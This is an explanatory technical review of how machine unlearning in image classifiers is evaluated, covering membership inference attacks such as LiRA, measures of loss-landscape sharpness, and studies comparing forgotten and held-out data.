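# How loss-landscape sharpness separates unlearned data from held-out data after machine unlearning

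## What should unlearning achieve, and how does membership inference test it?

Machine unlearning is the task of making a trained model behave as if it had never trained on some of its data. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand the deletion of their data, but erasing a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Training a new model without the record would remove its influence, but would require a full training run for every request. Researchers have therefore developed faster procedures that edit the existing model, and they need a way to tell whether an edit has worked.

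Comparing accuracies can miss traces of the data a model was supposed to forget. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, found image classifiers that came close to a retrained model's accuracy after unlearning, but whose weights were a short distance from weights with very low loss on the forgotten data. This was not true for data the classifiers had never seen, and an attacker can use that difference to work out which data was forgotten.

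A classifier uses many weights to turn an image into a probability for each class. Training adjusts these weights to lower the *loss*, which for classifiers is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 means about 2.3.

The *forget set* consists of the training examples that the model has to unlearn, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. *Held-out data* are examples that the model never trained on, such as an ordinary test set. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and it is the standard for judging unlearning. A training algorithm $A$ turns a dataset $D$ into weights $A(D)$. An unlearning algorithm starts from $A(D)$ and the forget set $D_f$ and should produce weights that resemble $A(D_r)$, where $D_r$ is the retain set. Training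 is random, so two retraining runs give slightly different weights, and the comparison is strictly between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models.

A model that matches the retrained model can still classify forgotten examples correctly. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, removed 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The model retrained without those images still classified about 81% of them correctly, because it had learned the class from the other examples. When they removed the whole class, the retrained model misclassified every image in it. Removing scattered examples is called *sample-wise* unlearning, and removing every example of a class is called *class-wise* unlearning. A fair test compares the forgotten examples with unseen images of familiar classes in the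 sample-wise case, and with whole classes absent from the model's training data in the class-wise case.

The word "unlearning" is also ambiguous. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that it covers both undoing the effect of particular training examples and removing a whole concept or behaviour that those examples only sample. They propose calling the first problem "untraining". This includes deleting a person's data for privacy, though most of the literature still calls that unlearning.

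### Exact, certified and approximate unlearning

*Exact unlearning* gives the same distribution of models as retraining, and is usually done by retraining. A developer can reduce the computation by training separate models on separate slices of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them, but the combined model tends to perform worse.

*Approximate unlearning* changes the weights of the existing model to imitate the retrained one. Some approximate methods come with a guarantee. Under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-*certified* unlearning, for every set $R$ of possible models,

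$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no observation can be more than about 11% likelier under one model than under the other. Most proofs of such guarantees need a convex loss, meaning roughly a single bowl, which neural networks do not have. The methods in common use on neural networks are heuristics without any guarantee.

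### How the common methods change the weights

The main heuristics date from 2019 to 2023, and newer work mostly uses them as baselines. The simplest is fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set alone in the hope that the model will forget the rest. In the CIFAR-10 test with 100 images, Golatkar and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model still classified all 100 forget-set images correctly.

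Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. Used alone, it soon damages the model's performance on other data, so a common version combines it with ordinary training on the retain set. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, write this version, NegGrad, as minimising $\alpha L_r - (1-\alpha)L_f$, where $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the average losses on the retain and forget sets and $\alpha$ sets the balance. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes the approach's frequent failures to statistical dependence between the retain and forget sets. When the forget set is a random sample, raising its loss inevitably harms performance on test data too.

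Random relabelling gives the examples to be forgotten random wrong labels and trains the model on them for a few more iterations. Golatkar and colleagues used it as a baseline before *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) proposed it as an unlearning method that needs little compute, for whole classes or selected examples.

Influence and Fisher methods try to calculate the weights that retraining would have produced. They use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. If $B$ is the Hessian of the retain-set loss $L_r$, a Newton step moves the weights $w$ to $w - B^{-1}\nabla L_r(w)$. This would be the exact minimum of $L_r$ if the loss were quadratic. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) bases its guarantee on a step of this kind. For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues dropped the step and kept only random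 noise. They scaled the noise by the Fisher information, an approximation to the Hessian, so that the weights that matter least to the retain set receive the most noise.

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCRUB, which starts with two copies of the original model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that is trained. Training alternates between pushing the student's output probabilities away from the teacher's on the forget set and pulling them towards the teacher's on the retain set. This can make the forget-set error too high, so an optional last stage rewinds the student to the saved version whose forget-set error best matches the error on comparable held-out data.

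*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) updates only the half of the weights with the largest gradients of the forget-set loss. It trains them on the forget set with random labels and on the retain set. When the forget set was a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the resulting model differed from a retrained one by an average of 1.15 percentage points across three accuracies and a membership-inference measure. Random relabelling that updated all the weights differed by 7.15 points. SalUn took under three minutes, compared with 43 for retraining.

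### Memorisation

Some training examples affect the trained model much more than others. The *memorisation score* of a training example, which Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020, is the probability that a model predicts the example's label correctly when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when only that example is left out.

Suppose a training set contains a picture of a cat with the label "chair". If 95 of 100 models trained with the picture answer "chair", and 2 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. For an ordinary picture of a horse, 99 of 100 models trained with it might answer correctly, and 97 of 100 trained without it, for a score of 0.02. These figures are invented, but Triantafillou and colleagues use the mislabelled cat to make the same point. Atypical and mislabelled examples tend to score high because a model would not learn their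 labels from the rest of the data.

The score measures how much unlearning has to undo. A model can still recognise the horse after successful unlearning, but one that still labels the cat a chair was almost certainly trained on it. Tang and Khanna use the scores to rank forget sets by how hard they are to unlearn.

### Membership inference, from a loss threshold to LiRA

*Membership inference* means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so the simplest attack flags every example whose loss is below a threshold.

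Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed the limits of guessing membership from loss. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on half of the training images and had the attack guess which images from both halves were members. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, even though the attack should be surest of membership there. A low loss often just means that an image is easy to classify. The attack was good at identifying non-members, which made up all of the 1% of images with the highest loss.

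Their own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), instead tests whether a model's confidence on each example is more typical of models that trained on that example or of models that did not.

1. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, imitations of the target, on random subsets of similar data, so that each example is in the training set of about half of them.
2. For each example, the attacker records the probability $p$ that every shadow model gives to the correct label and converts it to $\log(p/(1-p))$. This scale stretches out differences near 0 and 1, and the values on it are roughly bell-shaped.
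3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the example and another to the rest.
4. The attacker queries the target model once and divides the likelihood of its value under the "in" distribution by the likelihood under the "out" distribution. A large ratio points to membership.

Suppose the target model gives a picture a probability of 0.99, which is 4.6 on the logit scale. If the "in" models average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the "out" models average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the likelihood ratio is about 24, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easier picture, the "out" models might average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the "in" models are unchanged, the ratio is then about 0.9, so the same 0.99 is almost no evidence either way. An attack that uses a single loss threshold would classify both pictures the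 same way, because their losses are equal.

With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At the same false-positive rate, the loss threshold identified essentially none. Kurmanji and colleagues later adapted LiRA to unlearned models. Other attacks compare a model before and after unlearning.

LiRA is still the benchmark for an attacker who has the compute to train shadow models, but its success depends heavily on the target model. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with stronger measures against overfitting. The share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and to 0.5% when training started from a model pretrained on other images, with no loss of accuracy on test data. A low attack score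 after unlearning may therefore reflect the original model's training as much as the unlearning method, and scores from heavily overfitted models probably overstate the leakage from a carefully trained one.

### Reading an attack's score

The *true positive rate* is the share of members that an attack flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. *Balanced accuracy* is the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members, or (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2. Random guessing scores 50%.

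An attack normally gives each example a score, and the attacker chooses the threshold above which an example counts as a member. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the *AUC* is the area under it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5.

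Both are averages, and an average can hide the people most at risk. Take 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and two attackers.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Balanced accuracy | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 41 | 1 | 52% | 98% |
| Attacker B | 520 | 480 | 52% | 52% |

Attacker B has learned almost nothing about anyone. Attacker A can name 41 of the members with near certainty but has learned nothing about the other 959. Both have an AUC of 0.52 if their scores carry no further information. They differ in their true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A reaches a true positive rate of 4.1%, while B, guessing at random among the people it flags, would get barely more than 0.1%. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1% or below.

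Even A's certainty depends on having equal numbers of members and non-members. If the 1,000 members were among 100,000 people, the same rates would produce 41 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only 29% of the flags would be correct. Jebreel and colleagues argue that evaluations should report this percentage under realistic proportions of members.

### What counts as success

An unlearning method can fail by doing too much. If the error on the forget set rises above that of the retrained model, the forgotten examples stand out because the model does unusually badly on them. Golatkar and colleagues saw this with random relabelling, which left the model's outputs on the forgotten images clustered near random guessing, unlike those of a model never trained on them. They called this a "Streisand effect", after attempts to hide something that only draw attention to it.

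Membership inference can also measure how badly unlearning fails. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained and unlearned models with different random forget sets, used a LiRA-style test to guess which candidate data each set had contained, and converted the success rate into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with forget data drawn at random, the bound was about 80 for both retain-set fine-tuning and gradient ascent, and 142.5 for a Hessian-based update. A formal guarantee with $\varepsilon$ this large offers no meaningful protection. The bound was near zero for a certified method that clips the weights and adds noise, but the audit had to test certified methods on six large batches instead of thousands of single examples, which limited how large a bound it could find. The result stayed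 near zero even when the certificate allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000. The large bounds are the firmer finding, although they assume an attacker who knows the model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

If a forget set is drawn at random from the training data, a model retrained without it should perform about as well on that set as on test data, since it saw neither in training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Fan and colleagues, the retrained model classified 94.8% of the forget set correctly and 94.3% of the test set. When Xiao and colleagues ran three membership attacks on models retrained without a random tenth of the data, balanced accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 51.4%. *SMI* (2026), a paper on auditing, likewise says that unlearned data should carry no trace that distinguishes them from data the model never used. An attacker trying to separate the forget set from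 held-out data should therefore do no better on the unlearned model than on the retrained one, at low false positive rates as well as on average.

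## What is a sharp loss landscape, and how is sharpness measured?

LiRA and the simpler loss threshold both judge an example by how confidently the model predicts it with its current weights. Two examples can get the same probability and still differ in how fast that probability would change if the weights moved slightly. The *loss landscape* captures this difference. For a data set $S$, it is the average loss on $S$ as a function of the weights $w$:

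$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(w;x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example with input $x$ and label $y$. A network with a million weights has a landscape over a million dimensions, and its current weights are one point in it.

The formula depends on $S$ as well as on $w$, so a model has separate loss landscapes for its retain set, its forget set and held-out data. The current weights are the same point in each landscape, but the loss around that point can differ. Training on the retain set brings the weights close to a minimum of the retain-set loss, which may not be a minimum for the other data. Calling an unlearned model "sharp" is therefore unclear unless we also say which data the loss is computed on.

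Most research on sharpness compares several models on the same training data to find out why some generalise better. For unlearning, the comparison is instead between unlearned and held-out data on a single model, and some of the usual measures are poorly suited to it.

### Slope, curvature and nearby minima

"Sharp" can mean that the loss has a steep slope at the current weights (given by the gradient $\nabla L_S(w)$), high curvature there (given by the Hessian $H_S(w)$), or a narrow minimum nearby. A landscape can be very sharp in one of these senses and not in another. For example, the invented single-weight loss $L(w) = 1 - e^{-50w^2}$ has a narrow well at $w=0$ and is nearly flat elsewhere.

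| Current weight | Loss | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bottom of the well) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 (on the wall) | 0.39 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (on the plain) | 1.00 | 0.0002 | −0.009 |

On the wall, the curvature is zero even though the loss changes quickly. On the plain, the slope and curvature are both negligible, and no measurement at that point would reveal the well half a unit away.

Xiao and colleagues report something like both cases in unlearned image classifiers. After class-wise unlearning, they find the model on "flat plateaus near sharp minima" of the loss on the forgotten class. After sample-wise unlearning, they find it on a steep part of the loss landscape for the forgotten examples. They call a difference between how a model behaves on forgotten data and on comparable data from outside the training set a *residual*. Measuring curvature at the current weights could miss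 the residual in either case.

### The usual measures

For a small change $\varepsilon$ in the weights,

$$L_S(w+\varepsilon) \approx L_S(w) + \nabla L_S(w)^\top \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H_S(w)\,\varepsilon .$$

Researchers often summarize the Hessian with two numbers. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Researchers normally estimate both without writing the matrix out, because it would have more than seven quadrillion entries for a network with 86 million weights.

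Other measures move the weights and record what happens to the loss. *Worst-case sharpness* is the largest increase within a distance $\rho$:

$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L_S(w+\varepsilon) - L_S(w).$$

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a training method called *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM). SAM minimises the worst loss within the radius, $\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L_S(w+\varepsilon)$, instead of $L_S(w)$. Finding the worst point exactly would be too slow, so each training step approximates it. The optimiser computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ straight uphill to $w + \rho\,\nabla L_S(w)/\|\nabla L_S(w)\|$, and computes the gradient again there. It then returns to $w$ and updates the weights with the second gradient. Each step therefore takes two gradient computations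 instead of one. Foret and colleagues suggest 0.05 as a default for $\rho$. In one of their tests on CIFAR-100, SAM lowered a network's test error from 18.8% to 16.5%.

A flatter training loss doesn't make a model more private. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal et al., 2023) tested CIFAR-100 models with LiRA, an attack that infers which examples a model was trained on. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 27% of the training examples after ordinary training and 31% after sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks flatter minima, even though the SAM models were more accurate on test data.

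*Average sharpness* replaces the worst change with random noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\rho^2 I)}\,[L_S(w+\delta)] - L_S(w).$$

*Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives both formulas in a more general form, with a separate scale for each weight. The same $\rho$ corresponds to very different distances in the two formulas. In a network with a million weights, noise with $\rho = 0.05$ moves the weights a total distance of about 50, because the small changes to individual weights add up.

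At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so for small changes to the weights, worst-case sharpness is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ and average sharpness is about $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the trace. Successful unlearning should leave the model away from any minimum of the loss on the forgotten data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines both measures at arbitrary weights, so they still apply, but worst-case sharpness then combines slope and curvature. With a gradient of length 1, a $\lambda_{\max}$ of 10 and a $\rho$ of 0.05, the slope can add 0.05 to the loss and the curvature at most 0.0125. A high worst-case value on the forget set may therefore mostly reflect a steep loss. Slope has little effect on average sharpness, because a random step is as likely to go downhill as uphill.

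### Averaging over examples

The size of a data set also affects some measures. Suppose each of 100 examples has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the others, and no two examples share a direction. Each example alone has a $\lambda_{\max}$ of 100. The Hessian of their average loss has a $\lambda_{\max}$ of only 1, because averaging divides the curvature in each direction by 100, but its trace is still 100, the same as for each example.

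Something similar happens in real networks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) start from earlier findings that single memorised examples tend to have high curvature, and argue that the high-curvature directions differ between examples. Averaged over many examples, the loss is therefore flatter along directions used for memorisation than along directions that many examples share. They tested this on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Removing the directions with low average curvature from two layers reduced the share of those random labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. Accuracy on validation images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the edit did not simply damage the model.

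A forget set can contain many sharp examples and still have an average loss that looks flat. Comparing the $\lambda_{\max}$ of 500 forgotten examples with that of 10,000 test images would be unfair, since averaging over the larger set dilutes each example's sharp directions more. Using equal sample sizes avoids this problem, as does computing sharpness for each example, or for small groups, before averaging.

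### Basin ratio

Tang and Khanna summarise a landscape with a *basin ratio*. They perturb the weights many times and calculate the share of the resulting losses within half a standard deviation of the original loss. A higher ratio is meant to indicate a flatter landscape. They drew inspiration from Wu, Zhu and E (2017), who argued in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* that training usually ends in minima that generalise well because their basins take up far more volume than those of poor minima.

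If the basin ratio uses the standard deviation of the perturbed losses themselves, making the entire landscape 100 times steeper leaves the ratio unchanged. For a bowl with loss $at^2$ and perturbations $t$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, the ratio is 39% whether $a$ is 1 or 100. For $at^4$, which has a flatter floor and steeper walls, it is 60%. Under this definition, the ratio describes the shape of a basin and cannot show by itself that the loss on one data set rises faster than on another.

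### How to plot a million dimensions

Pictures of loss landscapes show a two-dimensional slice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, described the method that most later work follows. They draw two random directions $\delta$ and $\eta$, each with one entry per weight, and plot

$$f(\alpha,\beta) = L_S(w + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$$

over a grid of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The centre of the plot is the model itself.

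Raw random directions give misleading pictures, because the same step is large for a network with small weights and small for one with large weights. Li and colleagues correct for this with *filter normalisation*. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer, or one neuron. They rescale each filter $d_{i,j}$ in the random direction to the length of the matching filter $w_{i,j}$ in the network:

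$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\|d_{i,j}\|}\,\|w_{i,j}\|.$$

A step of $\alpha=1$ then changes every filter by a vector as long as the filter itself. This is much larger than the radius that SAM uses, so a filter-normalised plot and a SAM-style measurement may cover quite different neighbourhoods of the same model.

Li and colleagues showed why the correction matters by training a CIFAR-10 classifier in batches of 128 images and again in batches of 8,192. When they plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions, the small-batch model looked flat and the large-batch model sharp. When they repeated the training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, the plot showed the opposite, although the small-batch model had the lower test error both times. The plots mainly reflected which model had smaller weights. With filter normalisation, the differences in sharpness were much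 subtler, and the sharper models had higher test error.

*Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) notes that, even with filter normalisation, the result depends on which random directions are drawn. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports networks whose losses still explode on the plot after filter normalisation, because normalising the weights does not control the layers' outputs.

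A more serious problem for unlearning is that random directions tend to miss narrow features of the landscape. In a network with $d$ weights, the average curvature along a random direction of length 1 is the trace of the Hessian divided by $d$. With a million weights, a single direction with a curvature of 1,000 adds only 0.001 to this average. The plot could therefore easily miss a valley that leads from the unlearned model to a minimum for the forgotten data. Plotting the loss along the line between two known sets of weights, such as those before and after further training, can reveal such a valley, but it does not show the loss on either side of the line.

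A fair comparison of forgotten and held-out data should at least use the same two directions for both loss surfaces and repeat the plots with several other pairs of directions.

### Curvature depends on confidence

Raising the loss on an example changes the curvature of that loss, even if nothing else about the example changes. This is easiest to see with two classes. The model gives the correct class a score $z$, called the *logit*, which corresponds to a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The logistic loss is $\ell = -\log p$. Its first derivative with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$, and its second derivative is $p(1-p)$.

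| Probability of the correct label | Loss | Size of the slope, $1-p$ | Curvature, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The curvature is highest when the model is undecided and falls again when it is confidently wrong. The slope keeps growing. The same factors appear in the curvature with respect to the weights, because the chain rule gives

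$$\nabla_w^2\,\ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla_w z\,\nabla_w z^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla_w^2 z .$$

Suppose unlearning lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.5 for a forgotten example. Even if the logit responded to the weights exactly as before, the first term would become 25 times as large and the second 50 times as large. The example would look much sharper only because the model had become less sure of it. A method that pushed $p$ down to 0.01 would return the first term to its original value but leave a very steep slope.

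A comparison between forgotten and held-out examples therefore needs to pair each forgotten example with a held-out example of equal loss. Matching only the average loss is not enough, because two sets with the same average loss can have different averages of $p(1-p)$. For example, suppose half the examples in one set have $p = 0.99$ and half have $p = 0.01$, while every example in another set has $p = 0.1$. Both sets have an average loss of about 2.3, but the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099 in the first and 0.09 in the second.

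With more than two classes, examples with equal loss can still differ in curvature with respect to the logits. The trace of this curvature is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. If a ten-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the trace is 0.18 when the other 0.9 all goes to one wrong class, and 0.9 when it is spread evenly over the other nine. A careful comparison would match the spread of the probabilities as well as the loss.

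Any difference that remains after matching comes from how the logits respond to the weights. This difference is interesting for membership inference because it gives information beyond the loss and the probabilities, which an attacker can already read from the model's output.

### The rescaling objection

The best-known criticism of sharpness measures is that they depend on the choice of coordinates. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling a network's weights can make it sharper by several standard measures without changing any of its predictions. Many networks pass signals between layers through *rectified linear units*, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 makes its outputs ten times as large, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 cancels this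 exactly.

For example, suppose a network with two positive weights multiplies its input by $w_1$, applies the rectifier and multiplies by $w_2$. Its task is to output 1 for the input 1, with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every pair with $w_1w_2=1$ has zero loss, and $\lambda_{\max}$ there is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for the weights (10, 0.1), although both networks give the same output for every input.

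For networks of this kind with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large $\lambda_{\max}$. The same holds for the trace, and rescaling can also produce high worst-case sharpness within a fixed radius. The total volume of the low-loss region cannot distinguish minima either, because it is infinite around every one.

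Several measures are designed to remove the effect of rescaling. *Adaptive* sharpness perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, so it gives the same value for (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the example above. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues from a similar two-weight example that the volume of a basin, estimated outwards from the model's weights, is less affected by rescaling than eigenvalues are. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes the general problem as unsolved, because other rescalings, such as those applied neuron by neuron, can still change the measures.

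The objection is strongest when comparing two models, such as an unlearned model and a retrained one, or a model trained with SAM and one trained without it. It is weaker when comparing one model on two data sets, because both landscapes then use the same weights. Rescaling those weights cannot create a difference between the landscapes for forgotten and held-out data if the two were identical before.

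Rescaling the weights can, however, change which data set looks sharper. Suppose the forget-set loss has a curvature of 4 along a weight in the first layer and 1 along a weight in the second, while the held-out loss has curvatures of 1 and 3. The traces are 5 and 4, so the forget set is sharper. If we multiply the first weight by $\sqrt2$ and divide the second by $\sqrt2$, the curvatures become 2 and 2 for the forget set and 0.5 and 6 for the held-out data, with traces of 4 and 6.5. The model's predictions are the same, but the held-out data are now sharper. The order is guaranteed to stay the same under this kind of rescaling only if one loss is more curved than the other in every direction.

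A claim that forgotten data are "three times sharper" thus depends on the coordinates, and sometimes so does the claim that they are sharper at all. Layer-by-layer results, or agreement between ordinary and adaptive measures, would make either claim more convincing.

### Curvature in the input

Some research on memorisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, define *input loss curvature* as the trace of the Hessian with respect to the input:

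$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\nabla_x^2\,\ell(w;x,y)\right).$$

For an image, input loss curvature measures how strongly the loss bends when the pixels change. Researchers use it as a proxy for the memorisation score because it requires only one trained model and therefore about a thousandth of the computation.

Input curvature differs from sharpness in the weights, as a linear classifier with $z = w\cdot x$ shows. The trace of the Hessian is $p(1-p)\|x\|^2$ with respect to the weights and $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$ with respect to the input. Two images with the same $p$ therefore have the same input curvature in this model, but the one with larger pixel values has more curvature in the weights. Both quantities contain $p(1-p)$, so comparisons of input curvature also need examples with matching losses. Input curvature also depends on the choice of coordinates, since Dinh and colleagues point out that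 preprocessing the inputs differently changes a model's sensitivity to them.

*Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that adding layers made networks more tolerant of changes to their inputs but less tolerant of changes to their weights. Results about input curvature, such as those on memorised training images, therefore cannot replace measuring how the loss on forgotten data changes with the weights.

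## What do loss landscapes of unlearned models look like?

Xiao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of forgotten and unseen data by plotting the loss around four unlearned image classifiers. Tang and Khanna also plotted loss surfaces, mainly to compare models trained with and without SAM. Other researchers have measured the loss along a path from one model to another instead of plotting a surface.

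### Forgotten and unseen data on the same model

Two of the four models had unlearned a whole class, and the other two a random 10% of the training images. The table gives average accuracies for each unlearning method, with the retrained model's accuracy in brackets. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad ones. RUM divides the forget set into groups of similar examples and unlearns each group in a way suited to it.

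| Unlearned data | Method | Network | Accuracy on forgotten data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-20 class | RUM | Vision transformer | 2.9% (0%) | 51.8% (51.3%) |
| One CIFAR-100 class | RUM | ResNet18 | 0% (0%) | 62.2% (62.6%) |
| 10% of CIFAR-20 images | Random relabelling | Vision transformer | 67.5% (69.1%) | 63.7% (69.2%) |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 images | Gradient ascent | ResNet18 | 85.7% (88.9%) | 89.8% (89.0%) |

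Xiao and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the forgotten data next to its loss on data it had never trained on. For class-wise unlearning, the unseen data were classes left out of training, and for sample-wise unlearning, they were ordinary test images. Bright areas mark low loss, and a dashed line shows how the weights move during fine-tuning.

After class-wise unlearning, the model lies on a flat plateau close to a sharp minimum for the forgotten class. Xiao and colleagues traced the dashed line from the plateau into this minimum by fine-tuning the model on the forgotten class, together with retained data to preserve the rest of its performance. When they fine-tuned on a class the model had never seen, the loss had still not converged by the end of the line. Enough training would teach the model that class as well, but the loss falls sooner for the forgotten class.

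After sample-wise unlearning, the model lies on a steep slope of the loss landscape for the forgotten images. Fine-tuning it on only the retained images moved it into a region of low loss for the forgotten images, while the loss on test images stayed about the same. Xiao and colleagues attribute the slope to ending unlearning before the model had converged on the retain set.

On CIFAR-10, models unlearned with gradient ascent were about four points less accurate on forgotten images than on test images. Accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the forgotten images were the less familiar ones, but only the forgotten images' loss dropped during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-20, accuracy did show a sign of the forgotten data. Models unlearned with random relabelling were almost four points more accurate on forgotten images than on test images, a gap that retrained models did not have.

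### How much the dashed lines prove

ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. A fine-tuning path in a space of that size keeps only about 0.04% of its length when projected onto a random plane, so a path that is easy to see in a plot suggests that the axes were chosen to follow it. Xiao and colleagues do not say how they chose their axes. If the axes follow the path, the plot will always include whatever low-loss region the fine-tuning reached.

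The plots therefore show that fine-tuning can quickly reach a low-loss point for the forgotten data, but not how wide the minimum is in the millions of directions outside the plane. If each plane follows its own fine-tuning run, the plots for forgotten and unseen data are different slices of weight space, so comparing their steepness by eye would be a mistake.

The four models also cover only three of the 11 existing unlearning methods that Xiao and colleagues tested. In addition, a class-wise plot can be misleading if the forgotten class is easy to learn. Any model that already recognises buses, for example, might learn lorries quickly. Plotting the same class on a retrained model could rule this out, but all the plotted landscapes are of unlearned models. An attack based on the same fine-tuning did no better than chance on retrained models, which is some indirect evidence against this explanation.

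The pattern may also hold only for image classifiers, or only when the weights are varied. *REMIND* (2025) reports that in language models the loss is flatter around forgotten text than around unseen text, but it varies the input instead of the weights.

### Basin ratios before and after unlearning

Tang and Khanna built forget sets from training images with high, medium and low memorisation scores, each about 5% of the training data. They plotted the loss on test data and on the forget set before unlearning, after NegGrad, and after Sharp MinMax. Sharp MinMax, their own method, trains one part of the weights with SAM on the retain set and makes the other part overfit the forget set. They made each plot for models trained and unlearned with standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and again for models that used an adaptive form of SAM for both.

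Tang and Khanna plot each loss surface along two filter-normalised directions and summarise it with the basin ratio. For the forget set with medium memorisation scores, unlearning lowered the ratio with both SGD and SAM, which they interpret as an increase in sharpness. The SAM models stayed flatter than the SGD models.

The exception was NegGrad with SGD on highly memorised images, where the landscape became flatter after unlearning. The effect weakened or disappeared as memorisation scores fell. Tang and Khanna call the flattening surprising and conjecture that gradient ascent acts as a regulariser, undoing some of the overfitting from the original SGD training. They leave testing this to future work.

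This exception counts against a simple rule that unlearning leaves a sharper landscape. One might expect the clearest sharpening on highly memorised images, because their influence is the hardest to remove. Part of the explanation could be that NegGrad trains the model to be wrong about the forget set, and the loss on an example has little curvature once the model is confidently wrong. If this were the only cause, the flattening would appear on the forget set but not on test data. The higher basin ratio may also reflect a change in the basin's shape rather than its steepness.

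The plots also provide little evidence about whether forgotten data look different from held-out data. They include both kinds of data for the same model, but Tang and Khanna selected the forget sets by memorisation score. Highly memorised images are often atypical, so their loss surface would probably differ from that of ordinary test images even in a retrained model.

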